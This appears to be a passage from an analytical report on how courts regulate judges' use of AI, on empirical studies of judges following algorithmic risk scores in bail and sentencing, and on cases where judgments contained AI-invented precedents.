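| Drafting reasons | Yes, at the judge's request; no effect until validated | No express rule | Yes, on the judge's instructions | No express ban, but AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | No |
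| Deciding the outcome | No, apart from simple procedural steps | No | No | No | No |
| Disclosure to the parties | No duty in the decree's article on drafts | No duty in Article 15 | The judge's choice; automatic internal record | No general duty | No duty |

Almost all the rules in the row on outcomes bar AI from deciding cases. That rule is easy to accept because each jurisdiction can define deciding for itself, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. For example, a judge who signs an AI draft without reading it has made the decision under the Spanish decree, but under Quebec's guidelines she has already broken the rules by asking for the draft.

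Countries split differently over whether judges should disclose their use of AI. The English guidance starts from the tradition that judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. New Zealand takes the same view. The Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that Colombia's guidelines, by contrast, require judges to disclose whether and how they used AI in a decision, and which tool they used. Guidelines from a research society within the South Korean courts ask for such information above all in criminal cases, where using AI could significantly affect the rights of the defence.

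The English tradition works well for a textbook, which the losing party can also read, but less well for an AI summary that only the judge sees, because litigants cannot challenge a summary they have never heard of. Brazil's compromise, in which the judge may stay silent but the court's system records the use, helps people who audit the courts but does little for litigants. However, requiring every judgment to disclose AI use could prompt appeals over trivial uses such as a spelling check. Colombia's duty to explain how the judge used the tool at least lets the parties tell a spelling check from a draft.

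### May AI draft the reasons?

Those who oppose using AI to draft the reasons for a judgment argue that writing is part of deciding. Judges often begin with a provisional view and discover while writing that they cannot justify it. Suppose a judge leans towards the airline because there was a storm. She starts to write that no aircraft could take off, checks the weather report for the exact times, and finds that the runway had reopened three hours before the flight, so she has to abandon both the sentence and the result. If she had asked a language model to draft the reasons, it would have given her a fluent paragraph for either side, and she would not have found the problem that changed her mind.

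The argument gives a reason why reviewing a draft may be a poor substitute for writing one, even for a conscientious judge. It rests mainly on judges' experience of their own work and is stronger in some cases than in others. When the airline has filed no defence and the court has already issued two hundred similar judgments, the judge is unlikely to discover much by typing the standard paragraphs again. CEPEJ takes account of this by reserving AI drafting for highly standardised procedures. Quebec's guidelines make no such exception. The chief justices say in the accompanying press release, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), that generative AI cannot carry out the act of judging "even in part".

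The Canadian lawyer Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, defends the Quebec limits on another ground. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees anyone charged with an offence a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal, and Lee finds it strange to involve a system whose reasoning is opaque even to its designers in such a hearing. This argument rests on judicial independence, so it would apply even if judges lost nothing by not writing their decisions themselves.

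The usual reply is that judges have never written everything themselves. Law clerks draft many opinions for American judges, and German trainee lawyers draft judgments for the judges who train them. On this view, a judge who may sign a young clerk's draft after checking it may do the same with a draft from software trained on far more legal text than the clerk has read. South Carolina's supreme court accepts something close to this. Its policy forbids judges and staff to draft orders or opinions with generative AI only when they do so without direct human oversight and approval.

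The comparison with law clerks shows that using someone else's draft is not in itself a breach of judicial ethics. But a clerk differs from a language model in ways that affect the judge's control. The clerk works for one judge, usually after discussing the case with her, and can explain why a draft leaves out a piece of evidence. A model can also produce an explanation, but nobody can be sure that it describes what led to the omission. A clerk needs a day or more to write a draft, which limits how many the judge has to check, whereas software can produce sixty in a morning. A widely used model can also repeat the same mistake in courts throughout a country, while a clerk's mistakes affect only one judge's cases.

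These differences are reasons to regulate how the judge uses a draft, not reasons to prefer a clerk's prose. Brazil's rule partly does this by requiring the judge to give instructions first. A judge who has to tell the software what to decide about the storm, and why, has done much of the thinking that writing the decision would have required. She still loses the chance to notice a problem while writing, and a busy judge could reduce her instructions to "allow the claim". Even so, the Brazilian rule probably protects her judgment better than Spain's, which lets her ask for a draft before she has formed a view.

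Quebec's guidelines address only judges, not their clerks. A Quebec judge who would never ask a chatbot to draft her reasons could therefore receive a draft from a clerk who did, and have no way of telling. She would still be fully responsible for the judgment. The English guidance handles this better because it covers clerks and judicial assistants and tells judges to discuss AI use with their staff.

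In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), the Toronto lawyer Dmitry Shniger raises a further objection to Quebec's text, that it lists only prohibitions and risks. He accepts that judges should not use AI for legal reasoning or for drafting reasons, but he expects guidance to also explain how to use a tool. He argues that the list leaves a judge either to abstain whenever she is in doubt or to conclude that she cannot use AI at all without breaching the guidelines.

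This description is exaggerated, since the guidelines do list permitted uses, but their rules on data prevent most of those uses. Judges should not give a tool draft judgments, notes on a pending case or protected information. They must also check the parties' documents for hidden instructions before submitting them, though the guidelines don't explain how. The courts also advise against submitting recordings of hearings until someone has evaluated a tool for that purpose. A judge may therefore in principle ask for a descriptive summary of a witness's testimony, but she will rarely have a version of the testimony that she may upload. A secure AI system for the courts would remove much of this difficulty.

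It would not answer Shniger's other point, that AI is particularly good at finding inconsistencies. A program could detect that a witness said the runway reopened at two o'clock in one statement and at five in another. Quebec's checklist advises against asking AI to assess coherence, presumably because the next step is to assess credibility. The ban on submitting draft judgments also rules out using AI to check a judge's reasons after she has written them, the kind of use that the European Commission would exempt from the high-risk rules. Quebec's courts could allow such checks without letting AI draft any of the reasons, provided judges had a tool to which they could safely submit drafts.

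## Do judges follow the advice they are given?

Rules that leave the decision to the judge protect litigants only if judges use their freedom to depart from the advice. The best evidence on whether they do comes from American courts that give judges risk scores. Judges there often reject the advice, and in two randomised trials, showing it to them raised their agreement with it by only about six percentage points. But in Kentucky, a recommendation changed many bail decisions even though it added no new information about the defendants. In one large city, most judges who overrode an algorithm predicted defendants' behaviour less accurately than the algorithm did. So although frequent overrides show that judges feel free to disagree, they are not evidence that judges disagree in the right cases.

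### The trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County in Wisconsin tested the Public Safety Assessment at the first hearing after an arrest. The assessment uses nine facts about the defendant: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, earlier convictions for misdemeanours, for felonies and for violent crimes, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and earlier sentences to jail or prison. It does not use race or gender. A formula turns them into a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for a raised risk of violent crime.

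Another formula combines the scores with local considerations, such as how much risk the county tolerates, and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail. Defendants pay nothing to be released on a signature bond but must deposit money with the court before being released on cash bail. The judge, who in Dane County is a court commissioner, may accept, change or ignore the recommendation.

According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff calculated the tool's assessment for every case, but a case number assigned in order of arrival determined whether the judge saw it. Researchers could therefore compare judges' decisions with the tool's advice even when the judge had not seen it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results for 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial.

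| Tool's advice and judge's decision | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: signature bond. Decision: signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Advice: signature bond. Decision: cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Advice: cash bail. Decision: cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Advice: cash bail. Decision: signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

Judges agreed with the tool in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) when they did not see its advice and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) when they did. The difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the agreement would have occurred without the advice, presumably because judges and the tool consider many of the same facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the advice followed it 70% of the time, but in the interim data that figure is for judges who had not seen it.

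The advice had the most effect when it was harsh. Where the tool recommended cash bail, judges imposed it in 43.3% of cases without seeing the advice and in 51.6% after seeing it, so they still rejected nearly half of these recommendations. Where the tool recommended a signature bond, the share of defendants given cash bail fell from 14.9% to 11.4% when judges saw the advice. These changes almost cancelled each other out. Judges imposed cash bail in about a quarter of all cases whether or not they saw the advice, so the overall rate hides the tool's influence.

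The trial may have mismeasured the influence of the advice. The same judges handled both groups of cases, so they could have learned what the tool usually recommends and applied it in cases where they did not see its advice. That would make the measured effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' own biases could shift the estimate. The lawyers on both sides also received the assessment whenever the judge did, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the final results. Some of the effect may therefore have come from the lawyers' arguments.

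### Did the advice improve the decisions?

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble. Because of the selective labels problem, nobody can observe the first kind of error in a single case, but randomisation lets researchers compare the number of errors in the two groups.

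Suppose that 70 of every 100 defendants would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows the true number, but it should be about the same for defendants whose judges get the advice and those whose judges don't. If judges give signature bonds to 60 of these 70 without the advice and to 62 with it, the advice has spared two people an unnecessary cash bail. The difference would still be two if the true number were 75.

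Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions when judges saw the advice, whether the outcome measured was a missed court date, a new crime or a violent crime. The result was the same for men and women and for white and non-white defendants. Seeing the advice did not make judges noticeably better at choosing when to depart from it.

The finding that the tool alone does worse than judges and is needlessly harsh comes from the same trial, but it is less exact because no defendant automatically received the tool's decision. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the outcome is missing whenever the software would have been lenient and the human was not. The researchers could therefore calculate only a range for the difference between the tool and the judges. For violent crime,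 the judges did better if one unnecessary cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as one mistaken release. For missed court dates, it had to be at least 1.63 times as bad. The data did not favour the tool at any ratio tested.

The tool did poorly partly because of the threshold in the county's formula. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges who did not see its advice imposed it in 25%. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail too often, and a court could correct this by changing the formula.

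The final results confirm that judges responded to the advice but outcomes did not improve. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% received a signature bond when the judge had not seen the assessment, compared with 45% when the judge had. The effect on defendants with this score was considerably larger than the interim average suggests. Most of those who lost a signature bond because the judge saw the assessment got cash bail of $500 or less instead. Yet 28% of defendants in the group with the assessment were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

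Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, but stress that neither is certain. The assessment may have been poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Alternatively, bail may hardly affect behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail. If that is right, even perfect advice could not have reduced crime much, so the unchanged crime rate is weak evidence about how well the judges used the advice.

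### Stricter judges in Utah

A later trial of the same tool in four Utah counties produced a very similar rise in agreement, although the Utah judges were harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 first arrests. The judges made the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, the results of their own online search of the person's record and, in about half the cases, the tool's assessment.

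Judges imposed cash bail against the tool's advice in 52.7% of cases when they had not seen its assessment and 46.1% when they had. These figures appear to be shares of all cases, including those where the tool did not recommend release. If so, overall agreement with the tool rose from about 42% to 48%. Of the people the tool would have released without bail, judges released about 20% when they had not seen its advice and 28% when they had.

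In both Utah and Dane County, seeing the advice raised judges' agreement with the tool by about six percentage points. In Utah this mostly meant more lenient decisions, while in Dane County the harsher and milder changes nearly cancelled each other out. Agreement rose by similar amounts among judges who were milder than the tool and judges who were harsher, which is fairly strong evidence that the advice itself influences them. But the influence is limited. Utah judges still rejected more than 70% of the recommendations to release, even though the defendant was not there and they had no chance to notice remorse or a threat in the corridor. These judges were probably more cautious than the designers of the tool, or trusted the officer's account more.

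Whether the advice improved decisions in Utah depends on how harmful one considers cash bail. Imai and colleagues calculated the results under many assumptions, and decisions made with the tool generally looked better when they assumed cash bail was more harmful.

### A recommendation that judges could ignore

Sentencing has more aims than bail, so judges have more reasons to reject a forecast. In July 2002 Virginia began scoring people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent record and faced jail or prison under the state's sentencing guidelines. The state wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison to make room for violent ones. If someone scored below a cut-off, a tick on the cover sheet showed the judge that the person was recommended for "alternative punishment", such as probation or a shorter time in jail.

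*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares offenders just below the risk cut-off, who were recommended for an alternative punishment, with offenders just above it, who were not. The two groups are otherwise nearly alike, so a sudden difference between their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Offenders with the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of all offenders recommended for an alternative punishment received one.

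Stevenson and Doleac also measured the tool's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the state introduced it. Sentences fell for people with low scores and rose for people with high ones, so total imprisonment for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if habit made them more dependent on the tool.

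Many of the overrides benefited young offenders. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young people high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less blameworthy. If judges had followed every recommendation, young offenders' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older offenders, but it rose by only four. The judges may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that it mattered less than the offender's age, so these overrides should not be counted as errors.

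Judges also used their discretion in a way that is much harder to defend. They were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Across the state, the tool did not measurably widen the racial gap in sentences, although the data could not rule out a moderate increase. The gap did grow in the courts where the tool had most influence, partly because black defendants had higher scores to begin with. A statewide average would have hidden this. (Most of these sentences followed guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the scores while they negotiated, so "judges" here partly means prosecutors.)

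Virginia's judges must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, and they stay within them in about 80% of cases. But they could ignore the tool's recommendation and send the person to prison without giving written reasons, because the recommendation only added the milder punishment to the sentences that the guidelines allowed. This fits CEPEJ's concern that a duty to justify departures would discourage judges from departing, but it does not prove it, since judges may have found the guidelines more sensible than the tool.

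In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. If judges had followed it strictly, imprisonment would have fallen, but young people would have received longer sentences. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* attributes the small effect of pretrial tools on money bail and detention to judges' frequent disregard of the recommendations.

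Virginia used a separate tool for sex offenders, which could only raise the guidelines' recommended maximum sentence. Sentences still fell on average after its introduction. One explanation Stevenson and Doleac suggest is that a low score protects judges politically, because they can point to it as a second opinion if someone they release commits another crime. Several judges told them that releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime harms a judge's career more than imprisoning someone who would not have.

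### A recommendation without new information

A change in Kentucky's bail rules makes it possible to separate the effect of this kind of protection from the effect of the information in a forecast. Judges there already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so judges who already used the predictions learned nothing new about the defendant.

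Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that after a reform changed the recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants, decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for them relative to high-risk defendants, whose recommendation had not changed. Some of this rise could come from the risk predictions rather than the recommendation, because the reform also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had not been doing.

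To estimate how often judges had used the risk label before the reform, Albright compared their decisions on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk. The label changes there but the recommendation does not, so any jump in decisions shows that judges were using the label. The jump before the reform implied that they had used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

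Albright also examined people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. Judges could tell without software that these people were low-risk, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

These results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation shifts part of the blame for a mistake from the judge to whoever designed it. CEPEJ's experts similarly warned in 2018 that judges who overrode software would take on more responsibility. The idea also fits the finding in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) that, shortly before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

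This kind of influence does not obviously reduce a judge's control. A Kentucky judge who had always thought money bail pointless for minor offences, but feared bad press, may have become freer to act on that view. A judge has less of an excuse for detaining someone because an election is near and the software recommends it. In both cases, though, the decision may have changed while the judge's view of the defendant's risk stayed the same. A rule that judges should think critically about a score's accuracy would not address this.

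### When judges override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether overrides improve the decisions of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there required judges to release most defendants while minimizing misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests). Judges could not consider other aims, so researchers can treat an inaccurate prediction as a mistake more safely than in a sentencing study.

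The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look bad just for releasing more people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them get into trouble. If the algorithm released the 80 with the lowest scores and only 12 got into trouble, the judge's overrides made the selection worse. As in the bail simulations, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

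On average, the judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Their release rates, experience and political affiliations were much like those of their colleagues, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

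The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. The weaker ones gave too much weight to details that did little to predict misconduct, such as an address in another state. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors, including race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and money. This part of the evidence is tentative because the study covered only 62 judges and the survey recorded what judges said influenced them.

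Differences in measurement, tools and courts may explain why this finding seems to contradict the trial in Dane County, where judges did better than the tool. The Dane County tool was at a disadvantage because its formula recommended cash bail so often, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in severity and compared only whom the judge and the algorithm would release. A judge could therefore be right to reject a harsh formula in general and still be poor at identifying the individuals for whom it is wrong.

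The number of recommendations judges override is a bad measure of how well they exercise control. Two judges could reject the same number, one because she noticed a defendant's untreated addiction and the other because he was reacting to last week's news. A court can tell them apart only with data on how the released defendants behaved, and comparable data don't exist for most legal questions outside bail.

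### Can small averages hide deference?

The largest pooled estimate suggests that risk tools may reduce imprisonment and reoffending, but the evidence behind it is weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which Viljoen and colleagues (2019) calculated odds ratios of 0.63 for imprisonment and 0.85 for reoffending. If a court without a tool would jail 50 of 100 people, an odds ratio of 0.63 corresponds to about 39. If 30 of 100 would reoffend, 0.85 corresponds to about 27. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small, though jailing eleven fewer people per hundred would matter a great deal if the tools caused the drop. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Many compared courts before and after they adopted a tool, and a court that adopts one to jail fewer people may also be making other changes.

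Advice also had modest effects in laboratory studies. Participants in one experiment changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Green and Chen (2019) found that people predicted reoffending more accurately with advice than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants, but its effect differed by race among high-risk defendants. Together with the results from Virginia, this suggests that a court cannot judge a tool's effect on racial fairness from its scores alone, because people may follow the same score more readily for one group than for another.

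Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research does not suggest over-reliance, and that the declining influence in Virginia should calm fears of automation bias. There is a good case for this view, since judges in Dane County, Utah and Virginia regularly rejected the advice they were given. Spanish police officers, by contrast, reportedly left VioGén's score unchanged in 95% of cases.

But the conclusion is too broad. It describes the average judge, and the effects were larger among defendants with high scores, in Virginia's most responsive courts and in the weeks before an election. Automation bias also means following advice when it is wrong, and an overall rate of agreement does not show how often that happens. A better test is to look at mistaken recommendations. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) that did this with American sentencing guidelines, which were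 only advisory. Officials had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and when the result was too high or too low, the actual sentences shifted in the same direction, even though the errors contained no information about the offender.

Whether people see advice before or after forming their own view may also matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants weighed testimonies in a legal case with help from AI. When the AI was wrong, people who had given their own verdict first stayed closer to what the testimonies indicated than people who had seen the AI's assessment first. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first seemed to help in one experiment but made no significant difference in a larger one. This looks like anchoring, which experiments with professional judges have also found with other kinds of numbers. These results are only indirect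 evidence of how a judge would treat an AI recommendation in a real case.

Judges who receive risk scores seem to have formal control, and they are willing to use it. The evidence for effective control is weaker. Effective control also requires the skill and information to depart from advice in the right cases, and most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did not show this.

### From risk scores to draft judgments

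The studies of risk scores are a poor guide to how judges will treat drafts written by language models, and probably overstate how independent judges would be. In Dane County, imposing cash bail took a judge about as much work as granting a signature bond, so the trial measured how persuasive the advice was when following it saved no effort. A complete draft judgment can save a judge hours, but much of that time is lost if the judge rejects it. In Virginia, judges readily ignored a recommendation when doing so required no extra writing, which may be a sign that effort matters.

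It is also easier to disagree with a score than to notice a gap in a text. A judge who thinks a defendant is safe can see at once that a score of 5 conflicts with that view, but nothing in a draft that leaves out the airline's weather report alerts her to the omission. A low override rate for drafts would therefore be weak evidence of what judges think of AI.

A judge can check a draft more easily than a risk score, because a draft contains reasons and references while a score is often just a number. She can also correct one paragraph and keep the rest, rather than having to follow or reject the whole draft. Such partial changes make the draft's influence harder to measure, because a judge may rewrite three pages but keep the proposed result.

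The accuracy of the advice also matters. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system, and judges may have ignored it partly because it gave them little information. They might follow a better system more often, and be right to do so. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model, Llama 3, on the Dane County cases, and it recommended even more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed. But this is weak evidence about current models, because Llama 3 dates from 2024 and received only a short list of facts about each defendant. The test also doesn't show whether judges would defer to current models, since no judge saw Llama 3's answers.

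None of the court studies described here gave judges text from a language model, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document drafting out of their review. Quebec's pilot project did give real judges AI assistants, but it did not let the assistants draft judgments, and it relied on the judges' own reports of whether the AI had influenced them. A more informative experiment would give judges the same case file, some with a draft and some without, and plant an error in some of the drafts. It would count how many of the planted errors reached the final judgment and record how long each judge took. The judges without drafts would provide a baseline, since judges also make mistakes without AI. If judges with drafts finished in half the time but let through twice as many errors, a court could decide whether that trade-off was acceptable for a €250 claim.

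## What happens when a judge lets AI decide?

Some real judgments have contained errors like the ones such an experiment would plant. Higher courts have disagreed about whether these rulings can stand. South African judges upheld an order because the result was right, even though its author had cited a case that does not exist. A Quebec judge annulled an award because the arbitrator had effectively handed the decision to AI. India's Supreme Court treats any ruling that relies on an AI-invented precedent as no decision at all.

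### A school dispute in Johannesburg

*FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, concerned a divorced father who wanted to move his two children from an expensive private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer who serves as a judge temporarily, refused to allow the move. In March 2026 he also ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal. The father challenged this second order before three judges.

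Shortly before the hearing in May, the father's lawyers filed a list of 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's ruling (the court's own table has 12). Several were wrong reference numbers for real cases, a mistake that people also make without AI. The acting judge had also attributed a passage from one case to another. His most serious error was citing *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, a case that does not exist, in five paragraphs. A senior law librarian and a court researcher confirmed the list. The father's lawyers also accepted that the mother's junior counsel had not supplied the false references, although the ruling named her as the source of some.

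Two of the three judges declined to discuss AI. They upheld the order because changing schools mid-year would harm the children and the father could afford the fees. His own counsel had conceded that the errors did not make the ruling void. That concession allowed the appeal to proceed, since a void ruling would have left no order to appeal against.

The third judge, Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the *Lubbe* case, but made no finding, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to explain himself and it would have been improper to ask him in private. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of section 34 of the Constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a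 court. She then reconsidered the dispute using real cases and reached the same result as the acting judge.

Her remark on section 34 is not binding, because it concerns a situation that she did not find proven. In *The right to a human judge*, the law firm Webber Wentzel still expects the remark to influence later cases, and finds support for it in the Constitution, under which a "woman or man" may become a judge and must take an oath. These provisions are good evidence that a machine cannot hold judicial office, but they are less helpful in determining how much of the work a human judge may leave to one.

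Opperman looked for reported cases in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had expressly delegated the reasoning or the outcome to generative AI, and found none. This offers little reassurance, because a judge who had done so would be unlikely to say so in the judgment.

### An arbitrator's five invented authorities

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court (2026) went further than Opperman and found that a private arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI. An association of care-home operators and a public health body had taken a dispute to him. He ruled that a contractual deadline for giving notice of a disagreement was valid, citing an article, three judgments and an earlier award, none of which existed. The only other cases he mentioned were in his summary of the parties' arguments.

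The health body argued that the court had to hear an expert before it could conclude that he had used AI. The court answered that a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not. It had evidence that the reference numbers of the three judgments led to unrelated decisions, and a legal publisher had confirmed that the award did not exist. The Canadian technology lawyer Sookman (2026) regards these references as conclusive evidence.

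In Quebec, a court may not annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The judge rejected the operators' legal argument against the deadline, noting that the province's Court of Appeal had already accepted a similar notice requirement, but annulled the award on a procedural ground. The parties had to choose their arbitrator from a list of ten names and were entitled to a decision and reasons from the person they chose. They had agreed to accept that person's mistakes, but not a chatbot's. A court can therefore annul a legally defensible award if the arbitrator did not write it.

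The court's reasoning has a gap, however. The invented references show that the arbitrator did not check his text, but he may have decided against the operators himself and then asked a chatbot to write supporting reasons. The court partly addressed this by treating the writing of reasons as part of deciding. It also limited its ruling, so an award might stand if the arbitrator had used AI very little or only on a minor issue.

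A Canadian court's annulment of an arbitral award was the first publicly reported annulment because of AI-generated reasoning, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). Administrative Law Matters had argued that AI could help officials give better reasons than they would write alone, but had warned that a lazy official might let it make the decision (*You Couldn't Make it Up*).

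A Quebec judge was similarly suspected of using AI, although The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports only the suspicion. According to the article, La Presse reported in March 2026 that a judgment referred to case law that did not exist. The incident added urgency to the Quebec courts' work on their guidelines for judges.

### India's rule of zero tolerance

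The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) applies a much stricter rule. In August 2024 a company law tribunal in Mumbai opened insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another firm's loans. The tribunal relied on six precedents. Three did not exist, and the passages it quoted from the other three were not in those judgments. An appeal tribunal listed all six in its September 2025 ruling without noticing the errors. A lawyer for one of the company's directors pointed out the problem in the Supreme Court, and the bank swore that its counsel had not cited the cases, so they seem to have come from the Mumbai tribunal's own research.

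The Supreme Court held that such a ruling is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the invented material affected it only indirectly. It set aside both rulings without considering who was right about the guarantee, and told the Mumbai tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks.

The rule is easy to apply, and it gives judges a strong reason to check their references. But the bank, which had done nothing wrong, lost a ruling it had won almost two years earlier. A losing party could also get a sound judgment annulled by finding one bad footnote in it. In Quebec, a court weighs how serious the failure was and how far it affected the result, which is probably fairer but makes the outcome harder to predict.

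### A clerk, a leftover sentence and an open disclosure

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew their rulings. One ruling, in a New Jersey case about the drug company CorMedix, cited authorities for points they did not support and attributed statements to the defendants that nobody had alleged. A lawyer wrote to the court, and the judge withdrew the ruling within 24 hours, according to the Justice Speakers Institute. The other judge, in Mississippi, issued a corrected version of an order against a state law on diversity programmes in schools.

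Both judges later told a senator that a member of their staff had used the AI. An intern in New Jersey used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Mississippi used Perplexity, and both courts issued the drafts before the usual checks. A judge can therefore lose control of a decision without personally using AI. In *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, the Louisiana appeal judge Scott Schlegel calls early mistakes of this kind preventable. He would let AI help with citation checks, formatting and editing, but never supply the reasoning.

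In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a man's robbery conviction because the judgment still contained a sentence in which a chatbot offered the text ready to copy and paste. The appeal judges could not tell how much of the reasoning was the trial judge's own, and they ordered a new trial before a different judge. It was enough that the defendant could not know whose reasoning had led to his conviction, and the court did not need to find an invented precedent.

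Colombia's Constitutional Court reached the opposite result in ruling T-323 of 2024, on a Cartagena judge who had been open about his use of AI. In January 2023 he ordered a health insurer to waive the fees for an autistic child's treatment, and included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the judgment. The Constitutional Court found that his use of ChatGPT had not violated the right to due process, because he had based his decision on the law and the evidence, and the chatbot had not replaced him. But the court told judges to be transparent about using AI and to verify its output, and ordered the country's judicial council to issue guidelines.

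In this ruling, it matters whether the judge consulted ChatGPT before or after reaching his decision. If he decided first, the decision was his own, whether or not he should have consulted it. But he could have written the same text by asking ChatGPT first and building the legal reasoning around its answer. The Constitutional Court had to infer the order from the judgment itself.

### Why careful delegation leaves no trace

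Except in Colombia, these cases came to light because someone had been careless. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified more than 1,700 cases of AI hallucination by July 2026, but such a count can't include cases that nobody noticed. Opperman points out that errors in judges' texts are especially likely to go undetected. A lawyer's opponent has every reason to check the lawyer's references before the court rules, but a judge has no opponent to do this.

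Suppose judges sign 1,000 AI drafts without reading them, and 20 contain an invented precedent. At most 20 litigants can discover that their judge did not decide the case. If better software reduces the 20 to two, the judgments become more reliable, but 998 litigants now have no clue that this happened. Such improvement is likely. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) recounts a January 2025 ruling in which a South African judge described how ChatGPT had told her that a non-existent case was real. Software that looks up each reference in a legal database would rarely make that mistake.

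Invented references are also ambiguous evidence that a judge let AI decide. They may come from a party's lawyer, which is why the courts in Johannesburg and Delhi considered whether counsel had supplied them. Or the judge may have weighed every fact herself and used a chatbot only to find support for a point she already knew. A judge may also have issued a judgment without reading it, even if all its references are correct.

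A litigant who suspects that a judge let AI decide a case has few ways to prove it. Webber Wentzel explains that South African law keeps judges' deliberations confidential and presumes that they honour their oath unless there is cogent evidence against it. The best evidence would be the drafts and the chatbot's records, which the litigant cannot see. Asking the judge may not help much either. The judge in Loomis maintained, sincerely or not, that the risk score had made no difference, and few judges would admit to giving a case less thought than they should.

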